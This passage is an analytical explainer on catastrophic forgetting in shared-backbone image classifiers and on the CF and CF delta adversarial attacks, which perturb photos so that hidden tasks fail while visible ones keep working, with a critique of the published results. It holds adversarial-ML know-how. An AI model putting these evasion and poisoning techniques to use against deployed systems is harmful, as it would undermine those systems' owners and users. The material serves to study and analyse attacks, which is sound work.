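# How catastrophic forgetting can be used to attack models with a shared backbone

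## What is a shared-backbone model, and why does fine-tuning make it forget?

A shared-backbone model is a neural network that performs several tasks on the same input and shares most of the computation between them. Its backbone, the large common part, turns the input into a list of numbers called the feature vector. Each task has its own small head, which turns the feature vector into a prediction. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of performance on one task when someone trains a network further on others. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, note that researchers usually credit McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) with discovering it. Most work since then has tried to prevent forgetting, but an attacker can exploit it, because further training of a shared-backbone model tends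 to damage performance on whichever task it leaves out.

The running example is a face classifier that predicts from a photograph whether a person is smiling, has black hair, and is wearing lipstick. It is a cut-down version of a classifier that Zhe, Nagaike and colleagues (2024) built and then attacked in *Adversarial Attacks on Hidden Tasks in Multi-Task Learning*. Their photographs came from CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces with yes/no labels for attributes like these. The backbone was a ResNet-18, a small standard image network, and in the simplest version each head was a single linear layer.

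### One backbone, several heads

Write B for the backbone and H_i for the head of task i. The prediction for task i on an input x is

F_i(x) = H_i(B(x)).

For a yes/no task, a linear head has a list of weights w_i and computes its score as the dot product w_i · B(x), plus a constant that can be ignored here. A positive score means yes. All three heads use the same feature vector B(x) and differ only in their weights.

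Training needs a loss, a number that grows as predictions get worse. Each task has its own loss L_i, and the model as a whole minimises a weighted sum:

L = Σ λ_i L_i(H_i(B(x)), y_i),

where y_i is the correct label for task i and λ_i sets how much that task counts. Zhe and colleagues set every λ_i to 1. The training algorithm computes the gradient of L, which tells it how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, and then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. The smiling head's parameters get a gradient from the smiling loss alone. The backbone's parameters get one from all three losses at once.

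Sharing layers like this is the most common approach in multi-task learning, according to *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), and the savings explain much of its popularity. *Visual Perception Engine* (Łucki, Becktor and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot vision system with heads for depth estimation, object detection and image segmentation on one pretrained backbone. The system has 27 million parameters, 69% fewer than three separate models would need. In a speed test with eight tasks, one backbone with eight heads ran up to 2.3 times as fast as eight complete models run one after another.

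### What happens to the task left out

Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on new data, usually in small steps. *Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) compares it with two other ways to extend a shared model. One is to freeze the backbone and train only a new head, and the other is to retrain everything on the old and new data together. Both protect the old tasks, but joint retraining needs the old data, which may be gone or off limits, and Li and Hoiem found that frozen features typically do worse on the new task. (This second drawback has shrunk. *DINOv3* (2025) reports strong results on many vision tasks from a large frozen backbone.) So people fine-tune the backbone and leave the old heads unchanged.

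Now suppose someone fine-tunes the face classifier on hair and lipstick only. Let g_i be the gradient of task i's loss with respect to the backbone's parameters. One training step of size η moves the backbone by −η(λ_hair g_hair + λ_lip g_lip). There is no smiling term in it. To a first approximation, the smiling loss then changes by

ΔL_smile ≈ −η g_smile · (λ_hair g_hair + λ_lip g_lip).

If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the dot product is positive and the smiling loss falls too, but if they oppose each other, the smiling loss rises. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) starts from the same expansion for language models and uses it to predict how one step on new text changes the model's confidence in an old answer.

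For a model that has just finished joint training, the dot product is more likely to hurt the smiling task than to help it. At a minimum of the joint loss, the three weighted gradients on the backbone sum to zero, so λ_hair g_hair + λ_lip g_lip equals −λ_smile g_smile. Substituting this into the formula gives a change in the smiling loss of +η λ_smile ‖g_smile‖², which can't be negative. The jointly trained backbone balances three tasks, and fine-tuning on only two of them upsets that balance. This is only a tendency, because real training rarely stops at an exact minimum and new data never quite matches the old. More generally, joint training includes a term from the smiling loss itself, −η λ_smile ‖g_smile‖², that pushes the loss down at every step, and fine-tuning without smiling removes this term, so nothing corrects the drift.

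Measurements on language models are consistent with this explanation. The dot product is a sum with one term per parameter, and *Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) found that 50–75% of parameters contributed harmful terms, which generally outweighed the rest. These proportions may well differ in a small image network. Ren and colleagues add that a few strongly conflicting updates can cause the harm abruptly, or many weakly conflicting ones can add up over a long run.

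*Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (Lehman and Stanley, 2026) suggests that much of the conflict between tasks such as hair and smiling comes from tangled representations, in which a change meant for some inputs also disturbs the network's behaviour on others. In the paper's two test settings, both regression problems, networks with cleanly separated internal structure forgot substantially less under the same fine-tuning. This evidence is suggestive, but these settings are very different from a multi-task classifier.

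The next link in the chain is the feature vector. After fine-tuning, the backbone B has become B′, and the same photograph produces different numbers. The difference, B′(x) − B(x), is the feature shift. Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, worked out in a simplified model what this does to the patterns that a backbone has learned. They treat each pattern (a curved mouth, say) as a direction in the space of feature vectors, and training can rotate that direction or shrink it:

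- A pattern that never occurs in the new tasks' data gets no gradient and stays where it was, unless the training procedure includes weight decay, a common setting that steadily shrinks parameters.
- A pattern that the old and new tasks use in the same way also survives.
- The worst damage falls on patterns that both use, but with opposite meaning, for instance as evidence for "yes" in one task and for "no" in the other.

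Adding heads makes forgetting worse. Each head changes the backbone along its own direction, leaving fewer directions in which an old pattern is undisturbed. Masip and colleagues derived all this by assuming that the relevant patterns are known in advance and that training adjusts their directions freely, which no real network allows.

Meanwhile the smiling head hasn't moved. In Li and Hoiem's words, the shared parameters change "without new guidance for the original task-specific prediction parameters". For a linear head the consequence is easy to write down:

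new score = w_smile · B′(x) = w_smile · B(x) + w_smile · (B′(x) − B(x)).

So the old score gains one extra term, the dot product of the head's weights with the feature shift. In an invented example with two features, the smiling head's weights are (2, −1) and a photograph of a smiling face has the feature vector (1.0, 0.4). The score is 1.6, and the classifier labels the face as smiling. If fine-tuning moves the same photograph's features to (0.1, 0.9), the score drops to −0.7 and the classifier labels it as not smiling, even though the head's weights haven't changed.

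The direction of the shift matters as well as its size. If the features had moved by (0.5, 1.0) instead, which is a slightly longer shift, the score would have stayed at exactly 1.6. In experiments, movement and forgetting go together, but it is less clear how best to measure the movement. *Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) found that, in one representative training run, the probability of forgetting an example rose substantially the more its features had moved. *Proxy-FDA* (Huang, Seto and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned large vision backbones and found that forgetting tracked a change in the overall distribution of features better than it tracked plain distance. This is roughly what we would expect if some long shifts are harmless.

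In a model with separate heads, little besides changes to the backbone can cause forgetting. *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* (2024) explains in its theoretical treatment that new training doesn't change the old heads, so only changes to the shared weights need to be restrained. The paper also notes that forgetting is generally milder with separate heads than with a single common output layer.

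Freezing experiments also link forgetting to changes in the shared layers. *Low-Rank Adaptation Reduces Catastrophic Forgetting in Sequential Transformer Encoder Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained text models on one task after another with different shares of the parameters frozen. Forgetting fell markedly only when more than 95% were frozen; models with 86.5% or 93.0% frozen still forgot about as much as fully fine-tuned ones. Changing a small share of the parameters in the shared layers seems to be enough to cause forgetting. *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter image-and-text model one component at a time. Tuning the vision encoder, which turns images into features for the rest of the model, caused the most forgetting. It lowered performance on the held-out tasks by 4.2 points on average, with relatively little gain on the new task.

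None of this shows whether the backbone has lost the information about smiling or still stores it in a way the old head can no longer use, but the classifier's user gets the same wrong answer either way.

### Attacking through the input

Fine-tuning damages performance on a task by changing the model, whereas an adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. The alteration must stay within a perturbation budget, ε (epsilon). For images, this usually means that no pixel value may change by more than ε. Zhe and colleagues used ε = 8 on the standard scale from 0 to 255, so a pixel with the value 120 could end up anywhere between 112 and 128.

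The standard way to find such an alteration is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write essentially as

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) ).

Each pixel's entry in the gradient ∇_x L is positive if making the pixel brighter would increase the loss, and negative if making it darker would. The sign function discards the size of each entry, so every pixel moves by the same small step α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then moves any pixel outside the budget back to its edge, and the attacker repeats the process from the new image. Mądry and colleagues started this procedure from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that it kept reaching nearly the same loss. This suggested to them that no other method relying on gradients alone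 would do much better.

PGD and fine-tuning both follow gradients through the same network, but fine-tuning updates the parameters on fixed data, while PGD keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input. The attacker can also replace L with any other function they can differentiate.

### What the attacker can see

To run PGD against the smiling task directly, an attacker needs the backbone, the smiling head and the correct label. Whether they have these is a question of access, and the literature distinguishes three levels. Zhe and colleagues define them like this:

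- White-box: the attacker sees everything about the model, including its architecture and parameters.
- Black-box: the attacker can submit any input and observe the output, but nothing more.
- No-box: the attacker can't even see outputs.

Usage varies a little. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, counts knowledge of the training data as part of white-box access, extends "black-box" to cover attackers with no knowledge at all, and calls everything in between "gray-box". No-box attacks can still work. In *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, Li, Guo and Chen (2020) trained models on a handful of images from the same domain, made adversarial examples against those models, and submitted the examples to a commercial celebrity-recognition service, whose average accuracy fell to 15.40%.

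An attacker may have more access to some parts of a shared-backbone model than to others. Many developers attach their own heads to a public pretrained backbone. If they leave the backbone unchanged, anyone who recognises it can download a copy and gain white-box access to that part, however well the heads are protected. Zhe and colleagues imagine a face-recognition gate that openly identifies visitors and also secretly estimates their age and gender. Identification is a visible task, which means the attacker can use its labels and outputs. Age and gender estimation are hidden tasks, and they are also target tasks if the attacker wants to break them. In the running example, let smiling be hidden and the other two tasks visible. The attacker can compute gradients for hair and lipstick, but can't run PGD on the smiling loss without the smiling head and labels.

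### Two ways to exploit forgetting

An attacker can use forgetting to make the model worse at recognizing smiles by fine-tuning it on hair and lipstick. This requires no smiling labels, and the attacker already has everything needed to do it.

An attacker can fine-tune a private copy of the model on the visible tasks so that it forgets, record how the feature vectors change, and then alter inputs so that the original, untouched model produces similar features. Zhe and colleagues call this the catastrophic forgetting (CF) attack. NIST uses the term "evasion" for attacks on the inputs of a finished model. Because the deployed model never changes, the attacker has to alter every photograph they want it to misread, and it still gets unaltered photographs right.

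The other option is to make the deployed model itself forget. The attacker inserts or modifies training data, which NIST calls data poisoning, and the owner unknowingly damages the model by training on that data at the next update. The model then fails on ordinary, unaltered photographs. This attacker needs some influence over the training data, which may be easier to get than it sounds. Kluss and Bunzel (2026), in *Catastrophic Learning*, point out that developers commonly collect such data from internet repositories of doubtful credibility.

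## How can forgetting be turned into an adversarial example?

Zhe and colleagues published the catastrophic forgetting (CF) attack in May 2024 and seem to have been the first to state the idea. One of them, Nagaike, had presented work under the same title at a conference in Nagasaki that January, according to the University of Tsukuba (2024). They designed the attack for an attacker who knows a lot about the model but nothing about the target task.

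### The hidden-task problem

The attacker can read the backbone's parameters. For the visible tasks, they also have labelled data and some access to the heads. For the target task they have no head, no outputs and no labels. They want an alteration δ, within the perturbation budget ε, such that

F_target(x + δ) ≠ y_target, and F_visible(x + δ) = y_visible for every visible task.

The second condition is what this literature calls stealth: the visible tasks should keep working.

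One of the two scenarios that motivate the paper is the face-recognition gate that secretly estimates visitors' age and gender. The other is a phone that listens for voice commands and secretly profiles the speaker, down to the number of people in the household and the topics they talk about. In both cases the "attacker" may simply be a person protecting their privacy. A visitor still wants the gate to open, and the phone's owner still wants it to obey commands, so stealth matters to them even if nobody is looking for attacks. (Zhe and colleagues tested only images, and someone walking past a camera doesn't control its pixels.)

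Secret profiling of this kind happens. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Cadillac Fairview Collected 5 Million Shoppers’ Images* (2020) describes how a property company put small cameras inside the information kiosks of 12 Canadian shopping malls and estimated shoppers' age and gender without meaningful consent. Snack machines at the University of Waterloo recorded buyers for the same purpose, according to Academica's *IPC report finds campus vending machines breached privacy rights*. But the CF attack needs at least one visible task to fine-tune on, and a mall kiosk has no openly declared face task. The gate suits the attack better because it openly identifies people.

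Each older attack fails on part of this problem. Projected gradient descent (PGD) on the smiling loss needs the smiling head, and training a substitute for that head needs smiling labels. Attacks on the backbone alone need neither the head nor the labels, and Zhe and colleagues used two of them as baselines. The Neural Representation Distortion Method pushes one layer's output as far as possible from its original value, while Dispersion Reduction flattens a layer's output by lowering its standard deviation. Both can damage a hidden task, but neither has a mechanism to protect the visible ones. The cross-task attack runs PGD on a visible task such as lipstick in the hope that a related hidden task fails too. This breaks a visible task by design, and the attacker has no good way to choose which one to attack.

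### The CF attack

The CF attack uses forgetting to find a direction that harms the hidden task and spares the others. With white-box access to the visible heads, it works like this:

1. Copy the backbone B and fine-tune the copy on the visible tasks only, keeping their heads fixed. The result is B′, which has forgotten the target task to some degree.
2. Feed the photograph x to B′ and record the feature vector B′(x).
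3. Search for a small alteration δ that makes the original backbone output nearly the same vector. That is, minimise ‖B(x + δ) − B′(x)‖ subject to the budget, where ‖·‖ is ordinary straight-line distance.

The heads have to stay fixed in step 1 because the altered photograph will go through the deployed heads. If the hair head could change during fine-tuning, it might adapt to a new arrangement of the features. B′(x) would then give the right answer with the new hair head and possibly the wrong one with the deployed head.

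Step 3 is the usual PGD loop with a different loss. Starting from x_0 = x, the attacker repeats

x_(t+1) = Π( x_t − α · sign(∇ ‖B(x_t) − B′(x)‖) ),

where the gradient is with respect to the pixels of x_t. The vector B′(x) comes from the unaltered photograph and stays the same throughout. The algorithm in the paper has a plus sign in place of the minus, which would push the features away from B′(x). This is probably just a misprint. A loop that really ran that way would have no reason to spare the visible tasks, and in the experiments they mostly kept or improved their accuracy.

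If the search succeeds, every deployed head receives roughly the features of the fine-tuned backbone. For a linear head with weights w, the new score is

w · B(x + δ) ≈ w · B′(x) = w · B(x) + w · (B′(x) − B(x)).

This is the same extra term that fine-tuning adds to an old head's score, but the attacker produces it by changing the photograph. The smiling head outputs what it would after the model forgot about smiling. The hair and lipstick heads output what they would after extra training on hair and lipstick, so they may even become more accurate.

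The attacker needs visible labels for fine-tuning, but the search in step 3 uses no labels, so the attacker can then alter new, unlabeled photographs.

The formula also contains nothing about smiling, the target task, which affects the result only by being absent from the fine-tuning data. The resulting alteration is therefore specific to everything outside the visible set, although Zhe and colleagues describe it as specific to the target task. If a gate secretly estimates both age and gender, the attacker gets one alteration for both and can't choose between them, but doesn't need to know what the hidden task is.

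An attacker might be able to check beforehand, from the feature vectors, whether a shared backbone was trained on a particular task. Abascal, Berrios and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning*. Their attacker collects as few as four samples from a suspected task, submits them to the backbone and measures how closely related the resulting vectors are. The vectors tend to be more closely related if the task was part of the training. The method worked with fresh samples, but better with the original training data. It works best on models trained with little data per task, so it may be a weaker test for a backbone trained on a large face dataset.

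### The CF delta attack

The CF attack's effect depends on how much forgetting there is to copy. If fine-tuning barely affects the smiling task, even a perfect copy of B′(x) will leave the smiling head with nearly the right features. Zhe and colleagues saw this in their results, where some tasks lost very little accuracy.

Their solution is to overshoot. They write Δ for the feature shift B′(x) − B(x) and aim for a point further along it:

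goal = B(x) + βΔ.

With β = 1, the goal is B′(x), which gives the original CF attack. With β = 10, the goal is ten times as far from the starting point in the same direction. The hypothesis for using a larger β is that even when little of a task is forgotten, its features still move in a direction that would cause forgetting if they moved further.

For a linear head it is easy to work out how large β has to be. Let s be the head's score on the original features, and s′ its score on B′(x). At the goal, the score is s + β(s′ − s). If s is positive and fine-tuning lowers it, the answer flips once

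β > s / (s − s′).

If forgetting removes 90% of a task's score, the prediction flips at a β of about 1.1. If it removes 10%, the prediction flips only above 10. If fine-tuning raises the score for a photograph, no positive β will flip the prediction, and overshooting makes the classifier more confident in the right answer. So the attack relies on the shift lowering the score for most photographs, which the attacker can't check.

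Overshooting also puts the visible tasks at risk, because a slight drop in the hair score becomes a large one when β is 10 or 20. The CF delta attack therefore adds a penalty, and the full problem is to minimise

‖B(x + δ) − (B(x) + βΔ)‖ + γ L_visible(x + δ),

where L_visible is the summed loss on the visible tasks and γ sets how much it counts. Computing this penalty does require the visible labels of the photograph itself.

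The paper's version of this formula has another error. It evaluates the penalty at x, the unaltered photograph, instead of at x + δ. Changing δ doesn't affect the loss at x, so the penalty would be a constant and would have no effect on the search. The experiments probably used x + δ, since Zhe and colleagues report that raising γ reduced the harm to visible tasks while having little effect on the harm to the target.

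### Choosing the settings blind

The attacker must choose three settings: β, γ and the number of fine-tuning epochs (passes through the data). Normally they would try several values and keep whichever did the most damage, but here they can't measure the damage.

Zhe and colleagues choose the settings using only the visible tasks, taking the largest values for which no visible task loses more than 0.1 in accuracy (ten percentage points). They reason that more epochs and a larger β should increase the effect on every task, so settings that start to harm the visible tasks probably do substantial harm to the target task too. On DeepFashion, a dataset of clothing photographs with separate tasks for garment category, sleeve length and neckline, they found that damage to the target and to the visible tasks did rise together. Their main results use β = 10 with no penalty, and β = 20 with γ = 1.

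The rule is sensible given what the attacker has, but visible accuracy measures the attack's harm to the visible tasks and only indirectly indicates its harm to the hidden one. When the visible tasks stay accurate, as they often did, the rule gives no clear reason to stop increasing β. The attacker also gets no warning if the hidden task still works. Zhe and colleagues had the hidden labels and could check the result afterwards, but a real attacker would have to trust that the pattern carries over.

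### A worked example

Suppose the feature vector has only two numbers. The visible head uses the first, the target head uses the second, and a positive number means yes. For a photograph x where yes is the right answer for both heads, the original backbone gives B(x) = (2, 1).

If a task forgets a lot, the same photograph might give B′(x) = (2.2, 0.1) after fine-tuning, so the feature shift Δ is (0.2, −0.9). If the task forgets little, the photograph might give B′(x) = (2.2, 0.9), so Δ is (0.2, −0.1). The table shows what happens if the attacker reaches the goal exactly.

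| How much the target task forgets | β | Goal | Visible task | Target task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 1 (CF attack) | (2.2, 0.1) | Right | Right, barely |
| A lot | 2 | (2.4, −0.8) | Right | Wrong |
| A little | 1 (CF attack) | (2.2, 0.9) | Right | Right |
| A little | 2 | (2.4, 0.8) | Right | Right |
| A little | 10 | (4.0, 0.0) | Right | On the boundary |
| A little | 11 | (4.2, −0.1) | Right | Wrong |

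For the strongly forgotten task, the CF attack removes almost all of this photograph's score, but it fails because the remaining 0.1 is still positive. Doubling the shift is enough to flip the answer. For the weakly forgotten task, β must exceed 10 to flip it.

In these cases the shift happens to help the visible task, but it won't always. If B′(x) were (1.7, 0.9), each unit of β would take 0.3 off the visible score and 0.1 off the target score. The visible answer would flip at a β of about 6.7, well before the target answer, and β = 11 would give (−1.3, −0.1), which is wrong on both tasks. The penalty is meant for this situation. The visible loss grows as the visible score falls, so with a large enough γ the search will settle further from the goal, at a point where the visible score is still positive, perhaps (0.5, −0.1).

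### Why the budget may get in the way

The table assumes that the attacker can move the features anywhere. In reality, they can change each pixel by at most ε, which limits how far the features can move.

If the budget lets the attacker move this photograph's features by at most 1.5 in any direction, they can reach the strongly forgotten task's boundary, which is about 1.02 away along Δ. The weakly forgotten task's boundary is about 2.24 away, so they can't reach it. The furthest they can get is (3.34, 0.33), where the target head still gives the right answer. Raising β from 11 to 100 makes no difference, because it moves the goal further away without changing the direction or how far the attacker can move the features.

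Most of that movement is wasted because the attacker doesn't know the target head. The weak shift raises the first number by 2 for every 1 it takes off the second. An attacker who could see the head would lower the second number directly and need to move only slightly more than 1.0, which is well within reach.

The best evidence of how far features can move comes from Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They took pairs of unrelated photographs, a source and a guide, and altered the source to bring its internal features in a network close to the guide's. With a limit of 5 out of 255 per pixel, they closed more than a fifth of the distance in 99.9% of over 20,000 pairs. With a limit of 10, only 8% of the altered images stayed closer to their source in feature space than two images of the source's class are on average. Larger limits brought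 the features even closer to the guide's. Zhe and colleagues' budget of 8 falls between these two limits, so it probably allows large changes to the features of an ordinary undefended network.

But the guide was a real photograph, so at least one image produced exactly the features that Sabour and colleagues were aiming for. B(x) + βΔ may not be the features of any image. A standard ResNet-18, for example, sets negative values to zero before averaging them into its final features, so none of those features can be negative. (This constraint is not in the two-number example.) If β is large, the goal can easily be one that no image can produce, even with an unlimited budget, and then the search can only get as close as possible.

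### Earlier attacks on internal features

Sabour and colleagues had already used the search step of the CF attack, minimising the distance between an altered image's features and a chosen vector under a per-pixel limit. *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) pointed out that the vector can be anything, including one that comes from no image. The CF attack introduced a new source for the vector. It uses B′(x), which describes the same face without some of the information the smiling head needs. Sabour and colleagues instead matched the features of a guide photograph, which replaces all of the image's content in the network's representation. On 100 random pairs, the network gave the altered image the guide's class 95% of the time. On a multi-task face classifier, matching a guide photograph would probably change the hair and lipstick answers along with the smiling one.

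The CF delta attack is closely related to the Intermediate Level Attack, which Huang, Katsman and colleagues presented in *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (2019). They wanted to improve transfer, because an adversarial example made on one network often fails on another. Their method starts from an existing adversarial example, finds the direction in which it moved the features at some middle layer, and then looks for a new alteration that moves them further in that direction. They reasoned that a bigger change to the pixels is easier to see, whereas features can move a long way while the image looks the same. In one test on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, examples made on a ResNet-18 by a standard iterative attack reduced a different network's accuracy to 44.4%. Applying the Intermediate Level Attack to those examples lowered it to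 27.5%.

The two methods are closer than they look. Write u for the distance and direction that the alteration has moved the features, B(x + δ) − B(x). Leaving out the penalty, the CF delta attack minimises ‖u − βΔ‖. When βΔ is much longer than any u the budget allows,

‖u − βΔ‖ ≈ β‖Δ‖ − (u · Δ)/‖Δ‖.

The first term doesn't depend on the alteration, so minimising the whole expression means maximising u · Δ. The basic version of the Intermediate Level Attack does the same, but with the shift from an earlier adversarial example instead of the forgetting shift. Once β is large enough, raising it further should therefore change very little.

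This also helps explain why the penalty matters. The dot product u · Δ increases with movement along Δ and is unaffected by sideways movement. When β is small, sideways movement adds to the distance from the goal, so the search avoids it, but when β is large, it adds almost nothing. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (Li, Guo et al., 2023) found that attacks which first fix a direction and then push along it inevitably stray from that direction, which can weaken them. In a shared-backbone model, straying could also harm the visible tasks, even if Δ itself is harmless to them.

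### Forgetting on purpose

Model owners sometimes want a model to forget certain data, for instance when a person asks a company to remove theirs. This is called machine unlearning. One standard method is to fine-tune the model on everything except the unwanted data, so that catastrophic forgetting erases what the model learned from that data. The CF attacker fine-tunes a private copy of the model in the same way.

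Some unlearning methods also work by altering the input. In *Forget Vectors at Play*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) leave the classifier's parameters unchanged and compute a single alteration that, when added to every image, makes the classifier mislabel the unwanted class but keep its labels for the others. They report that this works about as well as methods that approximate unlearning by changing the parameters. In *On-the-go Forgetting without Explicit Unlearning via ERASE*, Chakrabarti and Baranwal (2026) target part of a class, such as Persian cats within the class of cats. For each kind of cat, they average the signs of the pixel gradients that would increase the loss. They then combine the average for Persian cats with those for the other kinds, so that the alteration reduces accuracy on Persian cats but preserves it on the others. They apply the alteration only when the model's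 first answer is "cat".

Both methods are evidence that a frozen classifier can behave as though it had forgotten something when only its input changes. Sun and colleagues need labelled examples of the class they want forgotten, and Chakrabarti and Baranwal need to know which training images show Persian cats. An owner has this information, but the CF attacker has no labels for the hidden task and has to use the fine-tuned copy of the backbone instead.

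## How much damage did the attack do, and was forgetting the cause?

The CF delta attack did a lot of damage to hidden tasks, while the visible tasks kept working in most settings. The plain CF attack was much weaker. It's less clear that forgetting caused the damage, because Zhe and colleagues didn't run the comparisons that would distinguish forgetting from other ways of changing the features.

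### The main results

The experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on two datasets. The CelebA tasks were five yes/no attributes: male, wavy hair, wearing lipstick, smiling and black hair. (The paper's discussion section lists makeup instead of male, probably by mistake.) The DeepFashion tasks were garment category and sleeve length, with three possible answers each, and neckline, with four. The owner trained the model on 90% of the data, and the attacker had the other 10%. Each attribute was the hidden task in turn, while the others in its dataset stayed visible. The budget was ε = 8 throughout.

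The baselines were the three older attacks: the Neural Representation Distortion Method (NRDM) and Dispersion Reduction (DR), which both distort the backbone's features, and the cross-task attack on a visible task. Lu, Jia and colleagues (2019), in *Enhancing Cross-task Black-Box Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Dispersion Reduction*, designed DR to fool unseen models and used a budget of 16, twice the budget here. The result reported for the cross-task attack is the average over all the visible tasks.

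The table gives percent accuracy on the hidden task, for linear heads and white-box access to the visible heads. "Best baseline" is whichever competing method did the most damage, and CF delta uses β = 20 and γ = 1.

| Hidden task | Clean | Best baseline | CF | CF delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 97.66 | 59.27 (DR) | 89.16 | 37.44 |
| Wavy hair | 81.20 | 56.45 (NRDM) | 69.28 | 23.73 |
| Lipstick | 93.02 | 48.35 (DR) | 88.26 | 38.57 |
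| Smiling | 92.11 | 49.18 (DR) | 49.17 | 30.59 |
| Black hair | 88.18 | 66.14 (NRDM) | 88.95 | 41.66 |
| Category | 81.83 | 19.60 (DR) | 49.20 | 18.88 |
| Sleeve | 85.70 | 44.30 (NRDM) | 62.90 | 17.70 |
| Neckline | 70.88 | 40.10 (NRDM) | 64.65 | 29.33 |

The damage from the plain CF attack depended heavily on the task. The attack reduced performance on smiling to chance level, lowered it by less than five points on lipstick, and slightly improved it on black hair. It beat the best baseline only on smiling, by 0.01 points.

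CF delta did more damage than every baseline in this table, but its advantage was not always the 20% or more that Zhe and colleagues report over existing no-box attacks. In percentage points, it was below 20 for half the tasks: smiling (18.6), neckline (10.8), lipstick (9.8) and category (0.7). If they meant a relative reduction, for instance from 48.35 to 38.57 on lipstick, only category falls short.

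The near-tie on category may be partly luck. DR flattens the features, so different photographs may end up with similar feature vectors, and each head may then give almost every photograph the same answer. If so, a head's accuracy is just the share of images for which that answer is right. The results fit this quite well. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset, and 75.4% of the black-hair labels on those photographs are "no". Under DR, accuracy on black hair was 75.98%. For wavy hair the two figures are 66.1% and 67.29%. On category, accuracy under DR was 19.60% with linear heads and 19.50% with a separately trained set of non-linear ones, as we'd expect if both gave nearly every garment the same uncommon label. If they had given a common label instead, accuracy would have been higher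 and DR would have looked much weaker.

### Black-box access and non-linear heads

With black-box access to the visible heads, CF delta still cut accuracy to 22.89% on smiling and 16.92% on sleeve, but only to 46.69% on lipstick and 56.93% on black hair. It beat the best baseline by at least 20 points on three of the eight tasks.

Zhe and colleagues conclude that black-box attacks are weaker than white-box ones, but they compare black-box results for linear heads with white-box results for non-linear heads. With linear heads in both cases, CF delta did more damage with black-box access on four tasks: smiling, category, sleeve and neckline. Even stranger, under the plain CF attack, the score on black hair stayed at 88.95% with white-box access but fell to 72.84% with black-box access. Maybe the black-box version fine-tunes the backbone in a way that happens to do more damage on these tasks,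 or differences of this size may be ordinary variation between runs. The paper reports only one number per setting, so it's impossible to tell.

With non-linear heads and white-box access, CF delta did the most damage on CelebA. Accuracy fell to 11.39% on smiling and 21.83% on lipstick, and on all five attributes it was more than 20 points lower than under the best baseline attack. On DeepFashion, CF delta beat the best baseline by only about half a point on category and one point on sleeve. On neckline, the cross-task attack did more damage, reducing accuracy to 28.39%, compared with 36.85% for CF delta.

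### Did the visible tasks survive?

The paper's results tables make the damage hard to judge. Each cell gives two accuracies, one for the hidden task and one for the visible tasks, but the "clean" row gives the hidden task's accuracy for both. When smiling is hidden, that row shows 92.11 twice. The baseline for the visible tasks should be 90.02, the average accuracy on the other four attributes.

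The next table is based on the corrected baselines and on the assumption that the reported visible accuracy is a plain average over the visible tasks. "After" means after the white-box CF delta attack with β = 20 and γ = 1.

| Hidden task | Linear heads: before | After | Non-linear heads: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 88.6 | 99.8 | 88.6 | 99.6 |
| Wavy hair | 92.7 | 99.8 | 92.7 | 83.0 |
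| Lipstick | 89.8 | 99.8 | 89.8 | 95.0 |
| Smiling | 90.0 | 99.8 | 90.1 | 89.2 |
| Black hair | 91.0 | 99.7 | 91.1 | 93.5 |
| Category | 78.3 | 93.2 | 74.4 | 67.9 |
| Sleeve | 76.4 | 96.0 | 72.1 | 70.3 |
| Neckline | 83.8 | 97.3 | 79.9 | 72.4 |

With linear heads, accuracy on the visible tasks rose in every case. With non-linear heads, the attack lowered it by almost ten points when wavy hair was hidden, and by between two and eight points on DeepFashion. These losses are obscured by the original layout. For neckline, it puts a clean figure of 66.55 above an attacked figure of 72.42, which suggests a gain of six points when accuracy actually fell by seven and a half.

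On DeepFashion, visible accuracy depended heavily on the penalty. Without the penalty, at β = 10 and with linear heads, it fell by 42 points when category was hidden, 34 when sleeve was hidden and 17 when neckline was hidden. An attacker following the paper's rule, which allows no visible task to lose more than ten points, would have rejected these settings.

The baselines, NRDM and DR, were far less selective than CF delta. When smiling was the hidden task, they left the other four attributes at an average of about 62%. Neither included a penalty for harming visible tasks, so the comparison doesn't show how much of CF delta's stealth comes from forgetting and how much from the penalty.

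### Why visible accuracy rises to nearly 100%

Surprisingly, the attack makes the classifier better at its visible tasks. Zhe and colleagues attribute this to extra data. Because the attacker fine-tunes on a tenth of the dataset that the owner never used, the copied features should be better.

This is unlikely to be the full explanation. The owner already had nine times as much data, and a little more of the same shouldn't raise accuracy from 76% to 96%, as happened when sleeve was hidden. CelebA's labels are also too unreliable for 99.8% to be a believable score on new photographs. Among 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces, Wu and colleagues found contradictory labels for wavy hair in 441, black hair in 270, lipstick in 159 and male in 12. A classifier that gives both copies the same answer must get one wrong when their labels conflict, which limits average accuracy on the four attributes to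 about 97.8% on these duplicates. Harder cases should lower the limit further, since two people who independently labelled 1,000 CelebA photographs disagreed about wavy hair on 299 of them.

A more likely explanation is that information about the correct labels leaked into the altered photographs, though this is an inference. The leak could have happened in two ways.

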